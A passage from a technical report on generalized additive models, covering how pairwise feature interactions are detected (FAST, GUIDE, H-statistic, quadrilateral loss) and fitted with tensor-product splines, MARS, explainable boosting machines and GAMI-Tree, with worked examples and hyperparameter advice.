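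Because the data were artificial, Friedman and Popescu could also compare both models with the true function, without the noise. The errors were then 0.43 and 0.18, a 58% improvement, compared with 20% when the noise was included. So when data are noisy, an interaction can be large even if the gap between the two models' errors is small.

A gap between the two models means the GAM is missing something, but not necessarily an interaction. If the models come from different methods, the GAM's curves may simply be too smooth. The gap also doesn't show whether pair terms are enough, since no pair term can capture three-feature parity. Boosted trees with at most two splits each are a useful third model because each tree involves at most two features. If they predict as well as the unrestricted model, pair terms should be enough.

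The absence of a gap is weaker evidence. As the example of y = x₁·x₂ showed, two curves can approximate a product almost perfectly as long as the features stay correlated. The unrestricted model may also be a poor one. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), Lou, Caruana and colleagues reported error rates on a physics dataset of 28.8% for a GAM and 28.5% for a random forest, which averages many large trees. A GAM with selected pairs got 28.2%, so comparing the plain GAM with the forest understated what interactions could add.

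### How FAST ranks pairs

Lou and colleagues chose those pairs with FAST, a ranking method that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) also use. It works as follows:

1. Fit a GAM and subtract its predictions from the outcomes. The residuals contain whatever single-feature curves could not explain.
2. Take a pair of features and cut the range of each at one point, which divides their plane into four quadrants.
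3. Predict the mean residual in each quadrant, and add up the squared errors that remain.
4. Try every combination of cuts and keep the lowest error.
5. Do this for every pair, and rank the pairs from the lowest remaining error to the highest.

For example, suppose two features each take the values 1, 2 and 3, with one case for each combination. The outcome is 9 when both features are 3, and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit predicts 5 for the case with two 3s, 2 for cases with one, and −1 for the rest, which leaves these residuals:

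| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| x₁ = 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| x₁ = 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The squared residuals add up to 36. Cutting both features between 1 and 2 and fitting the four quadrant means reduces this only to 33.75. Cutting one feature between 1 and 2 and the other between 2 and 3 reduces it to 27. With both cuts between 2 and 3, the quadrant means are 1, −2, −2 and 4, which match the residuals exactly, so the pair's score is an error of 0.

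FAST goes through the data once per pair of features, rather than once for each combination of cuts as a naive program would. It records the number of cases and the sum of the residuals for each combination of values. Running totals (cumulative histograms) then give the sum for one quadrant at any cut, and subtraction gives the other three. In the example, the four residuals with both features at 2 or below sum to 4. All the residuals with x₁ at 2 or below sum to 0, so those with x₁ at 2 or below and x₂ above 2 sum to −4. Subtraction also gives −4 and 4 for the other two quadrants. The remaining error is the total squared residual minus each quadrant's squared sum divided by its number of cases: 36 − (16/4 + 16/2 + 16/2 + 16/1) = 0.

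When a feature has many values, they first go into bins with equal numbers of cases. With b bins, the time to check each pair of features grows with the number of cases plus b². Lou and colleagues found that about eight bins worked best, because using fewer misses some interactions and using more mistakes chance patterns for interactions.

For a yes/no outcome, the residuals have to be on the log-odds scale, because that is where the model adds its terms. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, divide the difference between the label y and the predicted probability p by p(1 − p), which approximates how far the log-odds should move. They then weight each case by p(1 − p).

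### How well FAST works

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 cases from an artificial function with ten features and 11 interacting pairs. Its top ten pairs were all correct, but it ranked the eleventh true pair below a false one. Two slower methods ranked all 11 true pairs above the false ones. One fitted every pair term in a single model and tested each for significance. The other compared restricted and unrestricted models and took almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the GAM.

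FAST needs many more cases as the number of features grows. Lou and colleagues generated random functions and scored FAST's rankings of feature pairs by average precision, which is 1 when every pair that interacts ranks above every pair that doesn't. With 10 features and a million cases, FAST usually scored 1. With 100 features, it needed a million cases or more to exceed 0.7, and it did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs.

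On real data, where nobody knows the true pairs, they compared FAST with random choices of the same number of pairs. On the physics data, random pairs left the GAM's error rate unchanged at 28.8%, while FAST's pairs reduced it to 28.2%. A telecommunications dataset hardly tests the ranking, because each model included 1,000 of at most 1,176 possible pairs. Random pairs did almost as well as FAST there, reducing the error from 21.6 to 11.4, compared with 10.6 for FAST.

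Because FAST cuts each feature only once, it is poorly suited to effects that rise and fall repeatedly. Suppose the outcome on a four-by-four chessboard is +1 on white squares and −1 on black. Row and column together determine the outcome completely, but the best pair of cuts removes only one ninth of the squared error, so a weaker interaction with a simpler shape can rank higher. Hu and colleagues saw this problem in simulations with two interactions built from sine waves. When the features had a correlation of 0.5, two programs that use FAST missed both interacting pairs, even with 500,000 cases. Their test errors were 0.457 and 0.443, of which noise accounts for 0.25.

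Hu and colleagues' own filter found both pairs, and their model had an error of 0.270. For each pair, the filter splits the data on one feature, fits a flexible curve in the other within each part, and then swaps the roles. It ranked all pairs of 50 features in about two seconds for 100,000 cases, so a better approximation can still be fast.

### Other tests for interactions

GUIDE, a program for building regression trees, also starts from residuals. Loh designed it to avoid favouring features that offer more places to split (*Regression Trees with Unbiased Variable Selection and Interaction Detection*, 2002). To test a pair, GUIDE splits each feature at its median and counts the positive and negative residuals in each of the four quadrants. It then applies a chi-squared test to the two-by-four table of counts to check whether the signs depend on the quadrant.

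In the nine-case example, with values equal to the median counted in the lower half, the quadrants contain 4, 0, 0 and 1 positive residuals and 0, 2, 2 and 0 negative ones. The chi-squared statistic is 9 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.03, though nine cases are too few for this test. Using only the signs of the residuals protects GUIDE from outliers but ignores how large the residuals are, and Lou and colleagues found it less accurate than FAST. GUIDE can also miss interactions because its cuts are fixed. On the chessboard, every quadrant contains equal numbers of white and black squares, so the test has nothing to detect.

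Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic examines a fitted model instead of residuals. It uses partial dependence, the model's average prediction when one or two features take given values and the others keep their values from the data. Write Fⱼ and Fₖ for the partial dependence on features j and k separately, and Fⱼₖ for that on both together, each shifted to average zero. Then

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

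where the sums run over the cases. This is the share of the pair's joint effect that separate effects do not explain, so it is 0 if the two features do not interact in the model.

The statistic can be large for an unimportant pair. If F = 10·x₃ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then H²₁₂ is 1, its maximum here, although the product accounts for only 0.01% of the variance of F. To measure importance, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. The statistic also depends on the scale of the model's output. If the two risk factors from the first table of this report are independent and equally common, H² is 0 for the model's log-odds but 0.058 for its probabilities. The right input for a GAM in log-odds is therefore the unrestricted model's log-odds.

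Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, measure how much accuracy a model loses without the interaction. For each pair of features, they fit a restricted model in which no tree may use both, and compare its test error with that of an unrestricted model. They count the pair as interacting if the difference exceeds three standard deviations of the unrestricted model's error over ten runs.

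This only works if the restriction does not make the model less accurate when the two features do not interact. A single decision tree would fail, because banning the second feature from every branch that uses the first can remove the second feature's own effect. Sums of trees avoid this by putting the two features in different trees. With 1,000 training cases from the function Lou and colleagues later used, the method detected six of the eight truly interacting pairs among the features it kept, and no false ones. In data on house finches, it found that the effect of location changed from year to year, which Sorokina and colleagues attribute to an eye disease spreading across the United States.

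### Four-point differences on a trained network

A modeler who already has a trained network can apply the four-point difference to it directly. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces ArchDetect, a method that does this for one case at a time, such as a single loan applicant. ArchDetect switches two features between the applicant's values and those of a neutral baseline, and computes the four-point difference of the output. It does so once with the other features at the applicant's values and once with them at the baseline, and averages the two squared results. It misses interactions that appear only when the other features are a mix of applicant and baseline values. Each score describes a single case, so a GAM builder would have to average the scores over many cases.

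The quadrilateral loss tests a whole network for additivity. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two cases x and z, swaps their values of feature i to get x′ and z′, and computes

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x′) − f(z′) + f(z)

If all combinations of feature values are possible, f is additive exactly when Qᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of cases. The mixed second derivative can't replace Qᵢ for piecewise linear networks, because it is zero almost everywhere even when features interact. Since Qᵢ compares one feature with all the others together, a large value shows that the feature interacts with at least one other, but not which. Di Cecco proposes a version for pairs of features but does not test it.

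Di Cecco also added the average of Qᵢ² to the training loss as a penalty. On California house prices, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the test error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interaction in the unpenalised network was therefore unnecessary for prediction, so measurements from a trained network can overstate how much interaction is needed.

The size of a feature's interactions before the penalty was also only weakly related to which ones survived it. In 20 training runs on four datasets, Di Cecco ranked the features by interaction before the penalty and again at the end of training. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. This is a reason to distrust rankings from a single network, though not direct evidence against FAST, which ranks pairs by how much they reduce the error. The interactions that survive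 a penalty are also not necessarily the ones present in the data.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table shows the amount for 30 features and 10,000 cases. It includes the H-statistic's worst case, which the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives as 2n² predictions per pair of features for n cases.

| Method | Models to fit | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| FAST | One GAM | One pass through the data for each of 435 pairs |
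| GUIDE's test | One GAM | One pass through the data for each of 435 pairs |
| H-statistic | One unrestricted model | Up to 200 million predictions per pair |
| Restricted models | 10 unrestricted and 435 restricted | Test error of each model |
| ArchDetect | One unrestricted model | 932 predictions for each case examined |
| Quadrilateral statistic | One unrestricted model | Four predictions per feature for each two cases compared |

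*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) extracts candidate interactions from a large pretrained model for tabular data. These candidates can include groups of three or more features, which FAST cannot identify.

### Correlated features

Suppose x₁ and x₂ interact, and x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂. FAST tests each pair separately, so x₁ and x₃ will also look like an interacting pair. The restricted-model test misses the true pair, because a model that is not allowed to combine x₁ with x₂ can combine x₁ with x₃ instead, and its accuracy hardly falls. When two highly ranked pairs share a feature and their other features are correlated, one of the interactions may therefore be spurious.

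Fitting the candidate pairs together helps identify false ones. When Lou and colleagues gave an irrelevant feature a correlation of 0.95 with a feature that interacts, FAST ranked a false pair among its top 20. They fitted all 20 pairs in one model, and the false pair's weight shrank quickly during training.

False pairs are more harmful when they displace true ones from the list. In another of Hu and colleagues' simulations, with a correlation of 0.5, both programs that use FAST left two of the eight true pairs out of their top ten. Increasing the data from 50,000 to 500,000 cases did not help. Hu and colleagues' own filter missed the same two pairs at first, but found them after the researchers added the selected pairs to the model and ranked pairs again using the new residuals. Once the model included the strong interactions, the false pairs that resembled them no longer scored well. Ranking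 in two or more rounds is therefore worth the small amount of extra computation.

Correlation can also make a model show an interaction that is absent from the true function. If two features are nearly equal, x₁·x₂ is close to x₁², so a flexible model may use the product to represent a curved main effect. Friedman and Popescu discourage this by favoring splits on features the tree has already used. Starting from a well-fitted GAM, as FAST does, also helps, because the curve for x₁ can capture the main effect first. However, the curves can also absorb most of a real product, which makes FAST more likely to miss a real interaction.

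### Regions with little data

Partial dependence requires predictions for combinations of values that may never occur, and this can distort estimates of interaction. Sorokina and colleagues showed this with the additive function x₁³ + x₂³. They computed Friedman and Popescu's interaction measure for data spread evenly over a square, then removed every case in which both features were positive. The estimated interaction rose from 0.024 to 0.082, though the function had not changed, because the model's predictions in the empty corner were not additive.

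The quadrilateral statistic has a similar weakness, because swapping one feature between two real cases can create an impossible case. For example, a house with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco would be in the Pacific. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) also warns that the H-statistic is unreliable when features are highly correlated.

One remedy is to measure only the effects of small changes near real cases. *SAILS* (2026) builds a test on these local effects. In its simulations, the test correctly classified a noise feature as non-interacting even though it was strongly correlated with an interacting feature. False positives became slightly more common when the data contained interactions among three or more features.

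FAST uses only observed cases, but a quadrant may contain very few of them. In the nine-case example, a single outlier of 9 in otherwise flat data would give the same table and the same perfect score. The number of cases that produced a pair's pattern is therefore worth checking before adding the pair.

### Unstable rankings and chance findings

Pairs with strong interactions tend to rank highly whatever the method, but the ranks of weaker pairs vary. On data about hourly bicycle rentals, Hu and colleagues' three programs produced the same top two pairs, but the interaction between hour and temperature ranked fourth in one model and seventh in another. Calculating the H-statistic on a sample of cases reduces computation but makes the ranking even less stable. Repeating the ranking on several random samples of the data shows which pairs are in the top group every time.

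A ranking of pairs also has a top ten even when the true function is additive. Testing 4,950 non-interacting pairs at the 5% level will flag about 250 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00001, which is too strict to detect many real but weak interactions.

Friedman and Popescu estimate what scores to expect when there are no interactions. They take the predictions of an additive model, add its residuals back in random order, and repeat the whole analysis on these artificial outcomes. The new data have the same features and similar noise, but no interactions. The same procedure works for FAST. Comparing the real scores with the highest score in each artificial dataset also accounts for the number of pairs tested.

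The procedure can indicate an interaction where none exists. Sorokina and colleagues applied it to the H-statistic on five noise-free datasets from the additive function x₁² + x₂², and it did so in three of them. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) proposes testing whether each interaction replicates. Its method finds the interaction's pattern in one model, checks whether an independently fitted model has the same pattern, and corrects for the number of pairs tested. This should remove false interactions that appear by chance in a single fit, but two models trained on the same correlated features could still agree on a false pair.

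### Requiring main effects first

A heredity rule shortens the list of candidate pairs before they are ranked. Strong heredity keeps a pair only if both features have main effects, while weak heredity requires a main effect for only one. If 10 of 100 features have main effects, strong heredity leaves 45 of the 4,950 pairs and weak heredity leaves 945.

Testing fewer pairs produces fewer chance findings. The rule also has some basis because most interactions also produce main effects, as products of positive quantities do.

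Strong heredity can still exclude a real interaction in ordinary data. *Regression tree models for designed experiments* (Loh, 2006) analyses an experiment on growing layers on silicon wafers, with four factors each set low or high. Factor D had a clear main effect and factor C had none (p = 0.44), but the interaction between them was strong (p = 0.0008). Switching D from low to high raised the predicted outcome by 0.84 when C was low, but by only 0.15 when C was high. Strong heredity would exclude this pair because C lacks a clear main effect, while weak heredity would admit it because D has one. A separate convention requires a model that contains a pair to also contain both main effects. This excludes no pairs, and here it would only add a small effect for C.

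Neither form of the rule can find an interaction that has no main effects, such as XOR. In *Improving the Precision of Classification Trees*, Loh (2009) simulated 1,000 cases in two classes arranged in a four-by-four chessboard pattern, and added eight noise features. Two programs that choose splits one feature at a time made no splits and misclassified 480 cases. Another such program misclassified only 27, but needed a tree with 46 leaves. Loh's method does almost the reverse of heredity by testing pairs when no single feature stands out. It misclassified 4 cases with a tree of 19 leaves.

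Lou and colleagues tested a related shortcut on five real datasets, choosing pairs of features by the strength of their main effects. FAST's pairs gave an equal or lower error on every dataset, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs. The difference was clearest on the physics data, where the error rate was 28.2% with FAST's pairs and 28.7% or 28.8% with the shortcut's, depending on how the shortcut combined the main effects.

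Because FAST can score every pair in seconds, saving time is no longer a good reason for a heredity rule. The rule still helps protect against chance findings when there are few cases per pair. Even then, requiring stronger evidence for pairs without main effects is safer than excluding them.

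## Fitting pair terms with splines and boosted trees

Each selected pair needs a surface f(x₁, x₂), which the model adds to its score alongside the curves. A GAM with these pair terms is called a GA2M. Builders mostly fit the surfaces with splines or boosted trees. Splines suit a few carefully chosen pairs and allow formal tests. Boosted trees can handle hundreds of pairs and millions of cases, but their surfaces consist of flat steps and their error bars are more approximate.

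### Building a surface from two curves

A spline curve in x is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, Σₖ βₖ·bₖ(x). Miller, Cornulier and Newman (2025), in *Adding structure to generalized additive models, with applications in ecology*, turn it into a surface by letting each weight βₖ vary with a second feature z. Every weight becomes a curve of its own, βₖ(z) = Σₗ ζₖₗ·dₗ(z), where the d's are the basis functions for z. Substituting this into the original sum gives

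f(x, z) = Σₖ Σₗ ζₖₗ·bₖ(x)·dₗ(z)

Statisticians call this a tensor-product smooth. Each product bₖ(x)·dₗ(z) is like a hill over one part of the plane, and the weight ζₖₗ sets its height. With ten basis functions per feature, one pair has 10 × 10 = 100 weights. All 435 pairs of 30 features would have 43,500 weights, so splines are practical only for a short list of pairs.

The penalty for roughness treats the two directions separately:

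λ₁ ∫∫ (∂²f/∂x²)² dx dz + λ₂ ∫∫ (∂²f/∂z²)² dx dz

The software estimates both λ₁ and λ₂ from the data. Koslik (2025), in *Tensor-product interactions in Markov-switching models*, uses time of day and day of the year to show why two are needed. An animal's behaviour may change quickly over a day and slowly over a year, so a single smoothing parameter would be wrong for at least one of them. Separate parameters also keep the choice of units from affecting the fit. If an analyst changes rainfall from millimetres to inches, λ₂ changes and the fitted surface stays the same. Thin plate splines, a common alternative, have one smoothing parameter and treat a unit of x as equivalent to a unit of z. This makes sense for two map coordinates but not for temperature and rainfall.

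Even an infinitely strong penalty does not remove the interaction, because the penalty is zero for any surface that is straight in each direction, such as a + b·x + c·z + d·x·z. A heavily smoothed pair term therefore shrinks to an ordinary product with one coefficient. The manual for mgcv, the most widely used R package for GAMs, lists bases with extra shrinkage that can remove the product as well (R Project's *Define tensor product smooths or tensor product interactions in GAM formulae*).

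### Fitting the interaction separately from the main effects

A tensor-product surface includes both main effects, since the hills can add up to a ridge that depends on x alone. An analyst who wants to see the interaction by itself can split the surface into parts:

f(x, z) = c + f₁(x) + f₂(z) + f₁₂(x, z)

In mgcv, ti(x) + ti(z) + ti(x, z) fits the main effects and the interaction as separate terms, while te(x, z) fits the whole surface as one term. The ti terms centre each feature's basis functions, so every curve they can form averages zero over the data. A product of a curve in x and a curve in z could reproduce a main effect of x only if the curve in z were constant, and centring rules out constant curves. With ten basis functions per feature, centring leaves nine, so the split has 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 weights, as many as the single surface. Koslik notes that both versions can represent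 the same surfaces, but the split gives each main effect its own smoothing parameter. A main effect can therefore be wiggly while the interaction is nearly flat.

Adding te(x, z) to separate curves for x and z is a mistake. Any curve in x could be moved between its own term and te(x, z) without changing a prediction, so mgcv has to find and remove the redundancy. The package's examples, reproduced on RDocumentation, label this model a "bad idea" and show the ti version as the proper one.

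Centring fully separates pair terms from single-feature curves only if the features are independent. Otherwise, a centred product still contains parts that the curves could represent, as in the earlier example of y = x₁·x₂. Purification moves these parts into the curves after fitting.

### Smoothing-spline ANOVA

Smoothing-spline ANOVA is an older and more detailed version of the same split. It divides the possible functions of each feature into constants, straight lines and a curved remainder. Multiplying the three parts for x by the three for z gives nine pieces, as *Knowledge Cascade* (2026) sets out:

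| | Constant in z | Straight in z | Curved in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant in x** | Constant | Main effect of z | Main effect of z |
| **Straight in x** | Main effect of x | Interaction | Interaction |
| **Curved in x** | Main effect of x | Interaction | Interaction |

The penalty applies to the five pieces that curve in at least one direction, each with its own weight. Two of the weights belong to main effects and three to the interaction, according to *An Asympirical Smoothing Parameters Selection Approach for Smoothing Spline ANOVA Models* (2020). The method can therefore allow a linear effect of x whose slope changes in a complicated way with z, while suppressing surfaces that curve in both directions. In its classical form, the method uses one basis function per case, so computation grows with the cube of the number of cases.

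### When a slope is enough

Sometimes the effect of x is a straight line whose slope depends on z. The pair term is then a varying-coefficient term, θ(z)·x, where θ is a smooth curve. Its four-point difference is (x − x′)·(θ(z) − θ(z′)), so x and z interact whenever the slope changes with z. With ten basis functions for z, the term has ten weights instead of 100, and a reader needs only one graph, of the slope of x against z.

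Miller and colleagues used such a term to model soil carbon in Scotland, with 1,922 samples from 609 locations. The logarithm of the carbon concentration falls roughly linearly with depth, but the slope varies by location, so their model fits a smooth map of slopes. Carbon falls slowly with depth in the Highlands and steeply around Aberdeenshire. The interaction involves three features (depth and the two coordinates of location), but a single map shows all of it.

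A varying-coefficient model usually also needs an ordinary curve in z. Without one, z has no effect when x = 0, and the zero point of x is often arbitrary. Shifting x by a constant c changes θ(z)·x to θ(z)·(x + c), which adds the curve c·θ(z).

If z is a category, such as a hospital or an individual animal, the equivalent is a separate curve in x for each category. Koslik describes a version that shrinks these curves towards a shared one, which helps when some categories have few cases.

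### MARS, an early automatic method

All the spline methods above leave the choice of pairs to the analyst. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which Jerome Friedman published in 1991, chooses and fits the pairs in one procedure. Its basis functions are hinges, max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), which are zero on one side of a knot t and straight on the other. At each step, MARS multiplies a term already in the model by a new pair of hinges. It tries every feature and knot, and keeps the product that reduces the squared error most. The constant counts as a term, so a step can add either a main effect or an interaction. A second pass deletes terms that contribute little.

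If the analyst allows at most two features per product, MARS produces a GAM with pair terms. But MARS can add a product of hinges in two features only after it has added a hinge in one of them, so it can miss patterns like XOR, as heredity rules do.

### When splines are the better choice

Splines are a good choice when there are few features and the analyst already suspects particular pairs. They become slow when the analyst doesn't know which pairs to test. Lou and colleagues found that, for their ten-feature test function, fitting all pair terms with mgcv took at least a thousand times as long as ranking the pairs with FAST.

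Splines are also useful when analysts need confidence bands. The roughness penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the weights, so the fitted model also gives a range of plausible surfaces. Analysts can also test whether a pair term differs from zero. *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space* (2026) derives a test for individual main effects and interactions. In the paper's simulations, this test detected real effects more often than mgcv's test and controlled false positives better. In theory, it is less precise for an interaction than for a single curve by only a logarithmic factor.

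These bands and tests assume that the analyst chose the pair before seeing the data. If the analyst picked it by searching through 435 pairs in the same data, the bands are too narrow and the p-value is too small. Choosing pairs on one half of the data and fitting them on the other avoids this, but makes the estimates less precise.

Splines also make it easy to build in what is known about an effect's shape. A cyclic basis makes the two ends of the hour-of-day curve meet at midnight. Miller and colleagues mapped Scotland using a smoother that treats the coastline as a boundary, so it does not smooth across the water between the two sides of an inlet.

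### The GA2M procedure

With many features or a very large dataset, boosted trees are usually more practical. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects part of the error left by the previous ones. Lou and colleagues first describe an ideal algorithm that refits the whole model each time it adds a pair. Since this would be too slow, they fit the model in two stages:

1. Divide the values of each continuous feature into 256 bins with equal numbers of cases.
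2. Fit a small tree to the residuals using one feature, multiply its predictions by a small learning rate, and add them to that feature's curve. Update the residuals and move to the next feature. Keep rotating through the features until the error stops improving.
3. Freeze the curves.
4. Rank all pairs on the remaining residuals with FAST, and keep the top K.
5. Boost the selected pairs on the residuals, using small trees that each involve one pair.

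Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, explain that a low learning rate makes the order of the features almost irrelevant. For example, if two yes/no features are identical and the learning rate is 1, the feature fitted first gets the whole effect. With a learning rate of λ, each feature in turn gets a share λ of the remaining effect, and the first ends up with 1/(2 − λ) of the total. At λ = 0.015, that is 50.4%, so the two curves are nearly equal.

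The trees for pairs need a special design because an ordinary decision tree chooses each cut by how much that cut alone reduces the error. After the main effects have converged, no cut on a single feature reduces the error. In the nine-case example from the description of FAST, the residuals in every row and column add up to zero, so an ordinary tree would make its first cut at random.

Lou and colleagues instead try every cut on one feature and, on each side of that cut, find the best cut on the other feature. They repeat this with the features swapped and keep the best tree. In the nine-case example, the best tree puts every cut between 2 and 3, and its leaf values of 1, −2, −2 and 4 match the residuals exactly. With a learning rate of 0.1, each tree removes a tenth of the remaining residual, so 22 trees remove about 90% of the original residual.

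### Why the main effects come first

A surface in x₁ and x₂ can represent any curve in x₁, so boosting curves and surfaces together would let the surfaces absorb part of the main effects. Suppose a yes/no feature has a main effect and no interactions, but appears in ten of the selected pairs. If the learning rate is small and every term is updated equally often, the effect would be split about equally among the feature's own curve and the ten surfaces. The predictions could still be good, but the feature's graph would show only about 9% of its effect.

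Fitting surfaces first would also make the model noisier, because it would estimate main effects from cells with few cases. With 64 bins per feature and 10,000 cases, each bin of a curve contains 156 cases on average, while each cell of a surface contains 2.4. It would also make the ranking of pairs less reliable, because pairs of features with strong main effects would rank at the top whether or not they interact.

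Freezing the curves has a cost of its own when features are correlated. Suppose y = x₁·x₂, and a third feature has no effect. All three are standard normal with correlations of 0.5. Because x₃ carries some information about the product, the best additive fit is

(7/18)·(x₁² + x₂²) + (1/18)·x₃² + constant

The surface for x₁ and x₂ can represent any function of those two features, so it can later cancel the false curves in them, but not the one in x₃. The harm is tiny here, about 0.4% of the variance of y, but it accumulates when there are many interactions and correlated features.

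Hu and colleagues measured this in a simulation with 45 interacting pairs and 500,000 cases. One pass through the two stages gave a test error of 0.261 when the features were uncorrelated and 0.563 when their correlation was 0.5. Noise accounted for 0.25 of each. Repeating the stages reduced the error with correlated features to 0.269. Every method in the comparison found all 45 pairs, so missing pairs do not explain the difference. Increasing the data from 50,000 to 500,000 cases only reduced the single-pass error from 0.609 to 0.563. For yes/no outcomes, repeating the stages made little difference.

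### What the explainable boosting machine adds

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) implements GA2M in InterpretML, an open-source library from Microsoft. After training, each curve is a table with one value per bin, and each surface a table with one value per cell. To make a prediction, the software looks up the case's value in every table and adds these values to the constant.

An EBM is also an average of several models. By default, the library trains 14 copies, known as outer bags. It trains each copy on a random 85% of the cases and uses the other 15% to determine when to stop. Averaging the copies smooths the graphs, and the standard deviation between them gives the error bars, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*.

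These error bars are usually too short to serve as confidence intervals, because any two copies share most of their training cases. For a plain average over one bin, the standard deviation between random 85% subsamples is only about 42% of the true standard error. Boosting is more complicated than averaging, so this figure is only a rough guide. All copies also contain the same pairs, so the bars omit uncertainty about which pairs belong in the model.

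Since February 2024, the library has not relied on rotation alone. Most steps are now greedy, meaning they update the term that most reduces the error. Boosting also begins with smoothing rounds, in which the trees cut at random points, as InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* explains. The best cut tends to fall in the same place each time, which produces an abrupt jump in the graph, while random cuts spread the change over the range. EBM graphs from before and after these changes are likely to differ even on the same data.

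### GAMI-Tree

GAMI-Tree, by Hu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, keeps the two stages but changes both. Its main-effect trees fit a straight line in each leaf instead of a constant. Its pair trees, like the team's filter, fit a line or a small spline in each part of the data. As a result, the model needs fewer trees and produces less jagged surfaces.

GAMI-Tree also uses each boosting step on the feature or pair that reduces the error most. The EBM version that the Wells Fargo team tested still cycled through all the features, so even irrelevant ones were updated regularly and picked up small false curves. Later versions of the EBM added greedy steps that address this problem, so the comparison may no longer hold.

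The most important change in GAMI-Tree is that it fits main effects, ranks pairs and fits pair terms repeatedly, for up to five rounds. By default, it selects ten pairs in each round. Later rounds can correct earlier curves. In one simulation, the first round gave an irrelevant feature a U-shaped curve, and the second round added a curve that nearly cancelled it. Later rounds also find pairs that stronger interactions had hidden. After the last round, GAMI-Tree purifies the surfaces.

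The extra computation is manageable, since one round with 100 trees took four to five minutes on 10 million cases with 50 features. Most of the evidence for GAMI-Tree's advantage comes from its developers' simulations, but the comparison between one round and several is convincing because only the number of rounds changed.

### Choosing the number of pairs

InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives these defaults for the EBM:

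| Setting | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 3 × features | 5 × features |
| Bins per feature for curves | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Bins per feature for surfaces | 64 | 64 |
| Smoothing rounds for curves | 75 | 500 |
| Smoothing rounds for surfaces | 75 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Rounds without improvement before stopping | 100 | 100 |

With 30 features, a classifier gets 90 pairs by default and a regression model gets 150. With seven features or fewer, a classifier gets every pair. The default went from no pairs to ten in January 2021, and a release in June 2025 raised it again, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. The library's reference page for regression still shows 0.9 pairs per feature. A published result for "an EBM with default settings" may therefore describe a plain GAM or a model with over a hundred pair terms, depending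 on the version.

The default favours accuracy over readability, since few people will study 90 surfaces. For regression, InterpretML reports that 25 to 50 pairs per feature tend to perform best. Even 25 per feature includes every possible pair in datasets with up to 51 features. InterpretML advises choosing the number of pairs mainly by how many surfaces people can interpret, and suggests starting with too many and dropping the least important.

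To choose the number of pairs, the builder can fit models with, for example, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 pairs and plot their errors on held-out cases. The smallest model whose error is within the noise of the lowest error is usually the one to keep. Lou and colleagues rank the terms by the standard deviation of each term's contribution across the cases. The builder should purify the surfaces first, or a surface may look important only because it contains a main effect. Refitting after dropping pairs lets the remaining terms take over any part of the dropped effects they can represent.

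Some pairs should be included or excluded whatever their rank. The EBM accepts a list of pairs, so a doctor who knows that a drug acts differently in older patients can require the pair of drug and age. If regulations require that the predicted risk never fall as a debt grows, the builder should exclude all pairs containing debt, because the surfaces could reverse the effect for some cases. The library can force a curve to be increasing after training, but it does not adjust the surfaces.

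### Bins, smoothing and stopping

A surface with 64 bins per feature has 4,096 cells. Trees combine neighbouring cells, so not every cell needs its own data, but small datasets may need fewer bins. According to InterpretML, using more than 64 brings little benefit and considerably increases the fitting time. For splines, the analyst sets the number of basis functions, and mgcv's default of five per feature gives 25 weights per pair. Choosing too many does little harm because the penalty reduces their effective number, but choosing too few makes the surface too smooth whatever the penalty.

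Boosting for too long fits noise, and stopping too early misses real effects. Within an EBM, slight overfitting in each copy can improve the result, because averaging the copies cancels much of the noise. Stopping after 200 rounds without improvement instead of 100 gives slightly better models but can take much longer.

Bad choices often show up in the graphs or when the builder refits the model with another random seed:

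| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Jagged surface with stripes or isolated spikes | Too many bins or too little smoothing for the amount of data | Fewer bins, more smoothing rounds |
| A single cliff where experts expect a gradual change | Too few bins or too little smoothing | More bins or smoothing rounds |
| Pairs that vanish on refitting | Chance findings, or correlated features replacing each other | Fewer pairs, repeated ranking |
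| A clear curve for a feature known to be irrelevant | Curves frozen while features are correlated | Repeat both stages |
| Effective number of spline weights close to the maximum | Too few basis functions | More basis functions |
| Boosting that ends at the maximum number of rounds | Limit too low | Higher limit |

Changing a model's settings cannot make up for missing data. When Hu and colleagues fitted three programs to the bicycle rentals, the main-effect curves mostly agreed but differed most for heavy rain, which occurred in only 3 of the 17,379 hours. A surface for weather and hour of day would have values for heavy rain at all 24 hours, even though at least 21 of them had no observations. Plotting the number of cases in each cell beside the surface shows which parts are supported by data.

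## Fitting interactions with neural networks, including terms of three or more features

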